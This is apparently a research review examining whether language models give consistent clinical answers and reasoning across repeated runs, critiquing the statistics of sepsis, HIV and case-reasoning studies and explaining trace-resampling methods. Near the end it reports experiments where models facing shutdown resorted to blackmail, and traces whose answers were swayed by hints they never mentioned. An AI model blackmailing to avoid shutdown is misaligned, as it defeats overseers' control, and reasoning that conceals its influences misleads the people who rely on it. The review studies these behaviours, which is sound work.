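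The values also describe the quality of the writing. Two responses giving opposite advice could both score 3, and two giving identical advice could score differently because only one mentioned the cost of healthy food. The values therefore can't be compared with the kidney study's percentages as evidence of how often an answer changes. Changed answers would be easy to count for the questions that asked which of two children had the higher risk, but for those the article reports the majority answer from the three runs.

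### Consistency and correctness

D'Amario and colleagues concluded that high consistency across repeated runs did not indicate that a model's answers were correct. They ran their four best models ten times per question at three temperatures, and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how many of the ten answers were correct.

The models were weak, with accuracies of around a third at temperature 0, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that has learned something false about a hormone disorder will repeat it. A bias towards one option would also produce consistent answers that are usually wrong, and ClinicalGPT-base-zh, which scored no better than chance, often favored option A. The analysis also left out questions on which a model had no majority answer, where inconsistency might have been the clearest warning.

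For ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, Shyr and colleagues found no significant difference in repeatability between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases with four of the five prompts. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, correctly diagnosed cases had higher internal repeatability. Physicians had judged correctness by reviewing ChatGPT-4's answers in an earlier study, so their judgments don't show how many of the 100 new runs were correct. One decisive token has little effect on the repeatability scores, so I would not take these results as strong evidence that agreement on the diagnosis itself is uninformative.

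The sharpest contrast is in the HIV study, which measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If half of the answers were "yes", a kappa of 0.32 would mean that two runs agreed on about two questions in three. When Prosperi and colleagues submitted each question separately, Llama-3.3-70B's answers were the most consistent of any model's across runs, with a kappa of 0.96, but they agreed least with the reference answers, at 0.15.

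The reference answers are doubtful, though. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B wrote them along with the questions, and six experts rated the resulting scenarios 3.42 out of 5 on average. One question asked whether a person with HIV and a history of muscle disease would have a higher risk of muscle damage after starting atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The reference answer was "no", because atorvastatin doesn't interact with the patient's HIV drug. The models answered "yes" in 47 of 50 runs. Prosperi and colleagues point out that atorvastatin carries this risk on its own, so the models' consistent answer was probably better than the reference answer.

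Outside medicine, agreement between runs has predicted errors fairly well, as in the test on 198 difficult science questions. The two sets of findings are compatible if runs disagree on errors that come from uncertainty but repeat errors that the model has learned thoroughly.

### Whether difficult cases vary more

An explanation can only point out borderline patients, as the hedge did in the invented hospital, if the variation is concentrated in certain cases.

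The HIV study compared three types of question: whether two drugs are associated with a complication, whether starting a drug would cause one, and whether a patient would have avoided one without the drug. Models matched the reference answers much less often on the last type, which requires the hardest causal reasoning. They were still nearly as consistent on average, with a kappa for self-agreement only 0.05 below their overall kappa, though this varied widely between models.

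When the researchers attached a document, such as a treatment guideline, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.68 and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.96 to 0.78. The prompt with the document also asked for a brief explanation, which the original prompt did not, so the document may not be the only cause of the drop. With the document, GPT-4o was least consistent on the hardest type of question, at 0.58, but Llama was most consistent on it, at 0.83.

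Shyr and colleagues' detailed results show that repeatability scores differed less from one prompt to another for the undiagnosed patients than for the exam questions. Their abstract states more broadly that responses varied less for these patients, which would mean that harder cases are more stable. But the scores could be closer across prompts even if repeated runs of each prompt varied as much as they did for the exam questions. The undiagnosed patients also had longer and more detailed records, so difficulty was not the only difference.

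Wang and colleagues suggest that some chatbots changed their answers about genetic risk because two answers were almost equally likely, say 49% and 51%. That is plausible, but the answers changed when the prompt added that both parents were obese, so the added fact could have caused the changes.

The kidney study includes 20 patients for whom the guideline makes no recommendation about starting the drug, and we might expect the runs to differ most on those. The published percentages cover all 100 cases together, so we can't use them to check this or to tell how concentrated the variation is. Grok's runs disagreed in 11 cases. We would expect that number if Grok was equally likely to give either of two answers in about 15 cases and always gave the same answer in the other 85, but also if each run on every case had a 4% chance of giving an unusual answer. Ten runs per case would easily distinguish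 these possibilities.

The knee-replacement checklists give better evidence that the variation is concentrated in certain items. Of the 180 necessary items, 126 appeared in all three runs, 45 in one or two, and nine in none. If every item had the same 83% chance of appearing in a run, the expected counts would be about 104, 75 and one. Some items were clearly more stable than others, although this comes from one model and 24 patients.

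Ma and colleagues think that items may vary more between runs when the model has to combine information from different parts of the record. They could test this because their prompt made ChatGPT cite the evidence for every item it listed. If items with scattered evidence in the first run were missing more often from the other two, the cited evidence would help a doctor predict what another run would leave out.

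## How much the reasoning changes for the same patient and for similar patients

A doctor who wanted to guess another run's output would study the model's reasoning, which a count of changed answers leaves out. Yu's preprint, *Trajectory-Level Stability of Agentic Clinical Reasoning in Sepsis*, reran one model on the same patients and compared what the model wrote each time. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, compared models' reasoning about different patients with similar diseases.

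### Five runs on each sepsis patient

Yu took 550 patients from MIMIC-IV who met the standard criteria for sepsis (suspected infection and worsening organ function). Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters compressed to four bits each, assessed each patient at the start and again after 2, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours. Each time it received the data recorded so far, which Yu cut to 8,000 characters at the later times. It then filled in a form with a summary of the patient's condition, active problems, the likely source of infection, a severity level, recommended treatments, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a rationale. Yu ran the whole sequence five times per patient at a temperature of 0.7.

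The main score is divergence. For two runs at time t, it is a weighted sum of four distances:

$$D_t = 0.4\,d_{\text{sem}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{int}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{prob}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{cat}}$$

Here d_sem is the cosine distance between embeddings of the summary and rationale. The lists of treatments (d_int) and of problems (d_prob) are compared by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, and d_cat measures disagreement about severity and the source of infection. A patient's score is the average over all ten pairs of runs and all six times:

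$$\text{TDS} = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 6}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{t=1}^{6} D_t(i,j)$$

For the entropy score, software sorts the five outputs at each time into three clusters of similar texts. If p_k is the share of outputs in cluster k, then

$$\text{TE}_t = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log p_k$$

Temporal consistency measures whether the six assessments in one run fit together. It starts at 1 and loses a quarter of the violation rate v_i for each of four rules:

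$$\text{TCS} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} 0.25\,v_i$$

A run breaks a rule if a source of infection disappears and returns without explanation, if severity jumps from septic shock to low with nothing in between, if treatment doesn't fit severity (such as septic shock without antibiotics or fluids), or if a problem resolves and reappears without new evidence.

| Score | Average | Range across patients |
|---|---|---|
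| Divergence (0 = identical runs) | 0.558 | 0.436 to 0.655 |
| Entropy (1 = outputs spread evenly) | 0.920 | 0.865 to 0.960 |
| Temporal consistency (1 = no violations) | 0.918 | 0.767 to 1.000 |

Average divergence rose by 22.8% from the first assessment to the last. At each of the six assessments, all five runs listed identical treatments for between 0.0% and 1.4% of patients.

### Coherence within a run and agreement between runs

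In Yu's data, the coherence of a patient's runs was almost unrelated to how much those runs diverged. The correlation between temporal consistency and divergence was 0.09, so coherence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in divergence, and patients with more coherent runs had slightly more divergence. A doctor who checks whether one rationale is coherent therefore learns little about whether other runs would agree with it.

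For example, one run could attribute a patient's sepsis to pneumonia in all six assessments, while another attributes it to a urinary infection in all six. Both runs satisfy the rule about the source of infection, and a doctor who read only one would find no gap in it from which to suspect that the other run differed.

But the correlation compares patients with each other. Yu averaged coherence over each patient's five runs, so the result doesn't show whether the most coherent of the five is the most typical. The existing data could answer this if one calculated each run's coherence and its average divergence from the other four, then compared runs of the same patient. Divergence also differed little between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.035, so there was little variation for coherence to predict.

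A more serious problem is that the model may never have been given its own earlier answers. The preprint describes the input at each time as the patient's accumulated data and doesn't mention including the model's previous assessments. If they weren't included, each run was six separate queries, and its assessment at 24 hours is no more closely tied to its own assessment at 12 hours than to another run's. Joining the first three assessments from run 1 to the last three from run 2 would then give a sequence that is, on average, as coherent as a real run.

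In that case, runs could each keep to a different explanation, as in the pneumonia example, only by luck. A high consistency score would mean either that the runs mostly agreed on what the rules check, such as severity and the source of infection, or that the rules are easy to satisfy. Disagreement about severity and source makes up only a tenth of the divergence score, and the rest comes from the wording of the text and the two lists. The two scores would then mostly measure different parts of the output, so it would be unsurprising that they were almost uncorrelated.

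So the correlation supports a limited conclusion. A doctor who sees the severity and source of infection develop sensibly in one run has no reason to expect the next run to list the same treatments in the same words.

### Different treatments or different words

The divergence is more worrying the more it reflects clinical differences. Yu takes a score of 0.558 to mean that about half of the measurable content differs between two runs. But the preprint doesn't describe a step for matching different names for the same treatment or problem. Without one, the score can penalize a change of wording more than a change of treatment.

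In one invented pair of runs, both recommend antibiotics and intravenous fluids, but one adds norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and the other adds a blood culture. The runs also disagree about severity and about whether the patient has a kidney injury. In a second invented pair, both runs recommend the same treatments for the same problems but use different words for every treatment and problem. For example, one writes "IV fluids" and "pneumonia" where the other writes "fluid resuscitation" and "lung infection".

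| Distance | Weight | Different treatment | Same treatment, different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and rationale | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Treatments | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Problems | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Severity and source of infection | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Divergence score | | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The pair that would lead to identical treatment has the higher score, which is close to the average in the preprint. This similarity doesn't prove that wording produced the average, but a hospital can't tell from the average how much the recommended care varied. A clinician could have found out by comparing a sample of the lists.

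The figure of 0.0% to 1.4% has the same weakness, and it also depends on a very strict criterion, that all five lists match. Suppose there are ten possible treatments and the model includes each one in 90% of runs, independently of the others. All five lists would then match for only about 0.5% of patients, although any two lists would share about four-fifths of their combined items. The published agreement rate is therefore compatible with lists that were mostly the same, although Yu writes that the recommendations were almost entirely different from run to run.

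*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured variation between runs depends on the rule for deciding whether two recommendations match. The researchers ran two small open models five times on each of 50 tasks in MedAgentBench, a simulated record system in which an agent files orders for tests, drugs and referrals. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-4B's set of orders differed between runs in 10 of the 20 tasks where it ordered anything. When the researchers compared only the clinical content of the orders, and only in runs that placed one, none of the 20 differed. The differences came from orders that some runs left out or sent to the wrong address in the record system. These differences matter for the patient, since the server rejects an order sent to the wrong address, but they are not changes of treatment.

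They also left out the text label attached to each standard medical code. Two runs had ordered the same procedure under the same code, but one called it an "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other an "Orthopedic surgery referral". For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.05, counting such labels would have raised the number of tasks with different clinical content from none to 10 of 21. Yu's model wrote its treatments as free text without codes, so differences in wording probably affected its lists more.

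Some of the variation was still clinical. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama recorded a different code, value, drug or dose in 28 of the 43 tasks where it ordered anything. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that this rate applies to other models, and they note that sampling and four-bit compression may have compounded each other's effects in that experiment. Yu's model also used both, so some of its lists may well have differed in substance.

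The share of tasks in which any runs differ can also only rise as researchers add runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often two runs differ, a figure that other studies can compare with their own. For Llama at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed at least once across five runs in all 43 tasks, but two runs of the same task differed 78% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 50% and 29%.

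Studies that limit or standardize the answers report much more agreement. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions and standardized the answers before comparing them. All five sets of answers were identical for 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the benchmark and on whether the model had to look for the evidence itself. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, models made each of four difficult hospital decisions five times, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. These studies used different models and tasks from Yu's, so the difference between their figures and Yu's doesn't measure the effect of wording.

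### An entropy score with almost no room to vary

The entropy of 0.920 may be weaker evidence of instability than it looks against the maximum of 1. Yu interprets it as nearly all outputs landing in distinct clusters, which is impossible with five outputs and only three clusters.

If the five outputs are distinct texts, the clustering method, K-means, will normally fill all three clusters. There are then only two possible sets of sizes. Three outputs can share a cluster while the other two are alone, which gives

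$$-\frac{0.6\log 0.6 + 2(0.2\log 0.2)}{\log 3} = 0.865$$

Or two clusters can hold two outputs each and the third can hold one, which gives

$$-\frac{2(0.4\log 0.4) + 0.2\log 0.2}{\log 3} = 0.960$$

These are exactly the lowest and highest entropies that the preprint reports for any patient. Five rationales would score at least 0.865 whether they differed by one word each or recommended entirely different care.

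The average is no more informative. There are 25 ways to divide five outputs among three clusters: ten give clusters of 3, 1 and 1, and fifteen give clusters of 2, 2 and 1. If all 25 were equally likely, the average would be 0.922, almost identical to the reported 0.920, and the spread between patients would be about 0.019, compared with the reported 0.020.

This also explains why entropy stayed at about 0.92 from the first assessment to the last, which Yu presents as persistent diversity. It also undermines the claim that the near-zero correlations between the three scores show that they capture distinct aspects of instability, because a score that behaves like a random division of the outputs will be uncorrelated with almost anything.

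An average over pairs of runs, like the divergence score, is called a U-statistic, and it avoids the problem because it doesn't require choosing the number of clusters. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose U-statistics to measure the consistency of an agent's outputs, and measures based on kernels (functions that score the similarity of two items) for the path it takes. Either approach would still need a distance measure that counts "IV fluids" and "fluid resuscitation" as the same treatment.

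### Changes over time, confidence and altered records

Average divergence rose from 0.483 at the first assessment to 0.586 at 24 hours and 0.593 at 72 hours, and it rose for 85% of patients. Yu calls this instability amplification and compares it to systems in which small early differences grow into large ones. That explanation requires earlier assessments to influence later ones. If the model received only the patient's data each time, a strange assessment at two hours could not affect the one at 12 hours.

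A simpler possibility is that the model had more to write about as the record grew. Longer lists of problems and treatments are more likely to contain a mismatch, and most of the rise in divergence came in the first 24 hours, when a record goes from nearly empty to fairly full. Plotting divergence against list length would test this.

The agents in Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment did see their own earlier steps, so differences between runs could have accumulated. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, when a task's runs diverged, they typically did so at the agent's first step.

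Yu also claims in the preprint that the model's confidence is unrelated to its stability. This would matter to a doctor with a single run, because a confidence score is often her only hint about other runs. But the evidence is a correlation of 0.11 between divergence and how much the stated confidence varied across a patient's five runs. The doctor can't see that variation in one run, and Yu does not report how the confidence level, which she can see, correlates with divergence from patient to patient.

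Average confidence doubled over the 72 hours, from 31.6 to 66.0, while average divergence rose. But both could have risen because the record grew. At any one time, runs might still have been more stable for patients with a confidence of 90 than for patients with a confidence of 40. Confidence varied enough between patients for such a relationship to exist, with a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points at each time, and checking for it would need no new runs. The volatility of confidence averaged only 9 points, so the model's confidence seems to have been more repeatable than its lists.

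In a further experiment, Yu made small changes to 50 patients' records by deleting a clinical note, deleting a laboratory result, swapping two events, or adding noise to the laboratory values. Average divergence fell by only 0.003 to 0.005. For individual patients, the change ranged from −0.12 to +0.11, and divergence rose for about half of them. Yu concludes that sensitivity to small changes is a property of the patient, citing one patient whose divergence rose under all four changes and another whose fell under all four.

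Even if the changes had no effect, we would expect divergence to move in the same direction under all four changes for many patients. Each patient would have five equally noisy measurements of the same divergence, one from the original record and four from the altered ones. The original would be the lowest of the five for about ten of the 50 patients, so divergence would seem to rise under every change, and the highest for about ten others, so it would seem to fall. Running the original record a second time would have shown how much of the movement was chance.

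The sepsis study also tested only one fairly small model, at one temperature, and no clinicians reviewed the outputs. Yu acknowledges most of these limits and suggests that experts review the divergent runs. Until that happens, I consider the study good evidence that a small model at temperature 0.7 rarely writes the same assessment twice, but weak evidence about how often it would recommend different treatment for the same patient.

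### Turning reasoning into graphs

A doctor might also hope that a model's explanation for one patient will apply to similar patients. Researchers in medical education think experts reuse mental templates, called diagnostic schemas, that link a type of presentation to the possible diagnoses and the findings that distinguish them. If a model reused schemas in a similar way, its explanation for one patient with a kidney disease would help a doctor anticipate its reasoning about another.

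Patel tested this on 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The five models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the Sonnet and Opus versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, all run at a temperature of 1.0. Each model wrote one reasoning trace per case under each of three prompts, for a total of 750 traces. The baseline prompt asked for possible diagnoses with probabilities. The second told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis before revising it. The third, called structured reflection, required a summary of the problem, a balanced test of each diagnosis, and an explicit decision to defend or update it.

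GPT-5.4 then converted each trace into a graph. The nodes are clinical findings, diagnoses, findings that separate one diagnosis from another, cited evidence, and "qualifiers" (abstract descriptions such as "acute-onset"). The links show, for example, that a finding supports a diagnosis or counts against it. In one example, the model starts with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, at 60%. Nodules and swollen lymph nodes then count against it and in favor of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can also scar the lungs, and the model ends with sarcoidosis at 65%.

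Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against their traces and judged 98.4% of the links correct. The graphs included about 95% of the important relationships in the text, so they seem to be fair summaries of what the models wrote.

To compare two graphs, Patel combined five similarities:

$$S = 0.35\,s_{\text{motif}} + 0.30\,s_{\text{diag}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{find}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{qual}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{depth}}$$

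The motif term compares how often each kind of link occurs, regardless of the disease. The next three terms are the Jaccard similarities of the diagnoses, findings and qualifiers. The depth term compares the share of each graph's links that separate one diagnosis from another.

Patel grouped the cases by organ system and then by the similarity of their text, which put 44 of them in a cluster with at least one other case. If a model reuses its reasoning for similar cases, its graphs for two cases in the same cluster should be more alike than its graphs for two cases in different clusters. Average similarity was 0.475 within clusters and 0.472 between them. None of the 15 comparisons, one for each combination of model and prompt, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

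### How much the graph comparison could detect

This result is only weak evidence that models reason about each patient afresh, because the combined score was very unlikely to show anything else. Patel's breakdown attributes about 89% of the score to the form of the graphs, because nearly every trace contains many links from findings to diagnoses and few links of other kinds. Another 11% comes from qualifiers, because most graphs had none and the formula treats two empty lists as a perfect match. Shared diagnoses and findings contributed about 0.3%.

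Patel's calibration checks show this. The table gives results for the structured-reflection prompt. Its figures for similar and dissimilar cases pool the five models, so they differ slightly from the overall averages. The last column counts only matching diagnoses, findings and qualifiers, and gives no credit for empty lists.

| Graphs compared | Combined score | Clinical content only |
|---|---|---|
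| Same trace, converted twice by GPT-5.4 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| Same trace, converted by GPT-5.4 and by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Different cases, same cluster | 0.456 | 0.0021 |
| Different cases, different clusters | 0.458 | 0.0007 |
| Labels shuffled at random | 0.466 | 0.0006 to 0.0014 |

Pairs of graphs from similar patients scored no higher than graphs with randomly shuffled labels. When only content was compared, similar cases overlapped about three times as much as dissimilar ones, but both overlaps were close to zero. The difference was in the same direction for all 15 combinations of model and prompt, and was significant in seven after correction. Patel concludes that the difference is real but far too small to indicate a schema.

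I would be more cautious about that last step, because the content measure is unreliable. When GPT-5.4 converted the same trace twice, the content of the two graphs overlapped by only 0.43. With a different model doing the conversion, the overlap was 0.125, even though the text was the same. The conversion keeps the trace's own terms, so "creatinine of 3.2" for one kidney patient and "creatinine of 4.1" for another would count as different findings, even if the model reasoned from them in the same way. Patel tried a looser match based on embeddings, but it raised the overlap of findings within clusters only from 0.002 to 0.003. That match still required a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, and two laboratory values with different implications could have similar embeddings.

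Patel acknowledges that low reliability makes any true relationship look weaker, and describes the result as evidence against detectable schemas, not proof that none exist. The study also made no comparison with physicians, and expert doctors writing freely about 50 unusual cases might not have scored much higher.

When two models reasoned about the same case, their reasoning graphs were about as similar when both models were right (average similarity 0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484). Patel infers that accuracy and the structure of reasoning are different things, so two models with the same benchmark score may reason quite differently.

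These numbers give another reason to doubt the score. Two models that both get a case right have named the same diagnosis. If each lists five diagnoses and only the correct one is in both lists, their diagnosis similarity is one in nine, which should add about 0.033 to the combined score. Yet when both models were right, their graphs scored only 0.016 higher than one model's graphs for unrelated cases. The groups aren't strictly comparable, but the small gap suggests that the score often didn't count a shared diagnosis because the models worded it differently.

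The prompt for structured reflection led the models to produce 33% more analysis distinguishing one diagnosis from another, but it did not make their reasoning about similar cases more alike. For four of the five models, the similarity fell slightly. That makes sense if careful analysis depends on the details of each patient, since a model that ignored those details could more easily give uniform explanations.

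*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) compared rationales for case descriptions that differed only in the patient's pronoun. Most pairs of rationales had very similar meanings, but a long tail of pairs did not. The researchers read 200 pairs from that tail and found rationales that credited the diagnosis to a different symptom, put the same steps in another order, or added and dropped diagnostic steps even though the outcome was identical. We can't attribute a particular change to the pronoun without knowing how often the rationale changes when the model is given the same description twice.

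### Repeated runs on similar patients

The same gap limits Patel's study. It had only one trace for each model, case and prompt, so the high score of 0.825 compares two conversions of the same trace, not two runs of the model. If two runs on the same case had a similarity of 0.48, a score of 0.475 for similar cases would mean that the model's reasoning carried over to a similar patient almost as well as to another run on the same patient. If the two runs scored 0.70 instead, it would mean that the reasoning was fairly stable for each patient but didn't carry over to similar ones.

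The sepsis study includes repeated runs on the same patient but no divergence score for runs on different patients, which makes its same-patient score of 0.558 hard to interpret. If the score for different patients were 0.60, then 0.558 would suggest that the rationales were mostly generic or that the score mostly measured wording. If it were 0.90, the runs on each patient would have a good deal in common.

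For now, the two studies give doctors a reason not to rely on how an explanation looks. The sepsis runs gave consistent severity levels but not matching lists, and Patel's graphs had almost the same form whichever disease the model was discussing. Neither study shows that the content of an explanation is useless for predicting another run, because neither measured content well enough.

One experiment could combine their designs by running a model ten times on each case in clusters of similar cases, with nothing shared between runs. With a single model and prompt, Patel's 44 clustered cases would yield 440 traces, fewer than the 750 in the original study. This is practical, since *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) sampled 20 responses per case on 61 cases from the same journal. Before comparing the traces, researchers would translate diagnoses, findings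 and treatments into standard codes, and clinicians would check a sample of the matches.

Researchers could compare four kinds of pairs: the same trace coded twice, two runs on one case, two similar cases, and two unrelated cases. Coding the same trace twice would show how much of the difference comes from the coding itself, and the unrelated cases would show how much of the similarity comes from the form that all traces share.

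The pairs from a single case would be the most useful to the kidney patient's doctor, provided the researchers also recorded each run's final answer. They could then compare pairs that reached the same answer with pairs that didn't. If the reasoning was equally similar in both groups, that measure of similarity would not indicate whether two runs agreed. If the reasoning was less similar when the answers differed, the researchers would still need to check whether run 1 alone gave any sign that other runs might differ, for instance by naming a rival diagnosis that they went on to choose.

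Ten runs on each of 44 cases give 1,980 pairs of runs on the same case, but the 45 pairs from each patient share whatever makes that case easy or hard. The study would therefore be closer in size to 44 observations than to 1,980. After about ten runs per case, it would be better to spend the money on more patients.

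## Resampling a reasoning trace from chosen points

Comparing complete runs can show that the reasoning differs when the answers differ, but not which difference changed the answer. Two runs on the kidney patient might differ about her potassium and, as a result, in 20 later sentences. To find the sentence that changed the answer, researchers use resampling, in which they cut a single trace at a chosen point and have the model continue it many times.

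### The effect of a single sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model write 100 continuations, each starting with a new sentence. They also collected 100 continuations with the original sentence kept, by cutting the trace just after it. If the answers in the two sets differ, the sentence affected the outcome.

Some of the new sentences say much the same as the original. The researchers therefore count a replacement as different only if its embedding has a cosine similarity to the original of less than 0.8, the median in their data. The importance of sentence S_i is then

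$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

Here A is the final answer when the sentence stays, A′ is the answer when sentence T_i replaces it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

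It is 0 when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In an invented example, a model assessing a patient with a fever writes that her lactate of 4.1 suggests poor blood flow to her tissues. When this sentence stays, 80% of continuations answer "sepsis" and 20% "no sepsis". When a different sentence replaces it, the split is 50% to 50%. The importance is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

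This figure doesn't show the direction of the effect. It would be the same if keeping the sentence had lowered the share of "sepsis" answers to 20%, so a doctor would also need the percentages. Chance also affects the figure. If only ten of the 100 replacements were different enough to count, a sentence with no effect would still score about 0.05 on average. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates can vary a lot when fewer than ten replacements count.

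A cut before the first sentence gives 100 fresh runs, from which the doctor can see how often the model answers "sepsis" for this patient. Later cuts are more useful for finding where the answer could still change. In the example, the doctor would learn that the answer depended heavily on what the model wrote about the lactate, so a run that interpreted the lactate differently might well give a different answer.

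Bogdan and colleagues tested the method on ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. A smaller model from another family gave similar results.

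One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The trace was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until the model started converting the number to decimal in the thirteenth sentence. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, missed this sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation. If clinical traces work the same way, a doctor who looks for the decisive laboratory value could overlook a sentence such as "Let me check whether the guideline covers patients with kidneys this weak."

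### Points that come back

The model might omit the sentence about lactate but make the same point three sentences later. The answers would then hardly change, and the sentence would seem unimportant even if the lactate had determined the answer.

Macar and colleagues therefore cut the trace again wherever the point reappears, and repeat this until it stays away. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They also define a stricter measure of importance, which uses only continuations in which nothing similar ever returns:

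$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

If only 30% of continuations answered "sepsis" when they never returned to the lactate, the stricter importance would be 0.58 nats, compared with 0.22 before. A resilient point may also be more likely to appear in other runs, although resilience only measures whether the point returns in continuations of this trace.

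The stricter measure can overstate the lactate's effect, because continuations that never mention the lactate may differ from the rest in other ways. If the model tends to mention the lactate again when it is already likely to diagnose sepsis, the continuations without it will reach that diagnosis less often partly for that reason.

In a fictional scenario, four models faced shutdown and could resort to blackmail. Their sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the outcome. A clinical rationale could similarly give a reason that had little effect on the recommendation.

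### Replacements the model writes itself

Researchers can also edit a trace by hand and see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from the same model's other runs. For the rest, the model generated many candidates at the chosen point, and the researchers selected those with the intended meaning.

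In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the first three kinds of insertion changed the outcome very little on average. Sentences the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text immediately after them.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
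|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, generated at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

A handwritten sentence inserted into a trace often doesn't fit the preceding text, and the model tends to ignore it or quickly correct course. In one trace, the model had just written that shutting it down required a particular employee's passcode. The researchers inserted "But I'm not sure." and the model went on to the emails it had to answer without addressing the doubt. A sentence the model could have written itself fits the preceding text, so the model is more likely to build on it. An experiment that relies on handwritten edits can therefore make the reasoning look less influential than it is.

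Some of the difference may come from content, because sentences generated on the spot can be more specific than a stock expression of doubt. The pattern also didn't hold in mathematics, where handwritten sentences were the least likely to be ignored.

The third row matters most to someone comparing runs. A sentence that changed the advice in one run on the kidney patient might not change it if a researcher pasted the sentence into another run, because the second trace was about something else up to that point.

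### A hint that the trace never mentions

A trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

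Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations at each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the model received more of the trace, and no single sentence accounted for the change. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small decisions. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

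Some of the gradual rise would probably occur without a hint. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a model is generally more likely to reach the same answer as a trace when it receives more of that trace. Repeating the test with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise came from the hint. The change in "Wait" is better evidence in this respect, because it comes from comparing traces written with and without hints.

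Suppose the kidney patient's record includes a note from the doctor's colleague saying that the patient should probably start the drug. The note could make every run more likely to recommend the drug even if no rationale mentions the note, and a doctor reading one rationale might find nothing wrong with it. Repeated runs on the same record would still show the doctor how often the model recommends the drug, but she would have to delete the note and run the model again to learn the note's effect.

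### Effects that carry over to other traces

The experiments so far follow individual traces. Macar and colleagues also looked for effects that hold across many traces by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight prompts, each with a different résumé, on which the model gave mixed answers, saying yes 46% of the time on average. Each résumé appeared under four names that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man, or a White woman.

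They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, or 16,000 in all, and resampled only once from each sentence. They then sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters with similar meanings. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of "yes" when one of its sentences appears:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\bigl[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\,\bigr]$$

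Macar and colleagues report that similar sentences reliably had similar effects across traces. For all eight résumés, sentences noting that the question was whether to interview the candidate made "yes" more likely, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these sentences remind the model that an interview is a lower bar than a job offer. For one candidate, mentioning that he was bilingual made "yes" 5.9 points less likely.

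This is the best evidence from resampling that something learned from many runs carries over to other runs. Someone who knew these effects could read the first half of a new trace and adjust her forecast of its answer. To forecast a run that hasn't started, she would also need to know how often each kind of sentence appears.

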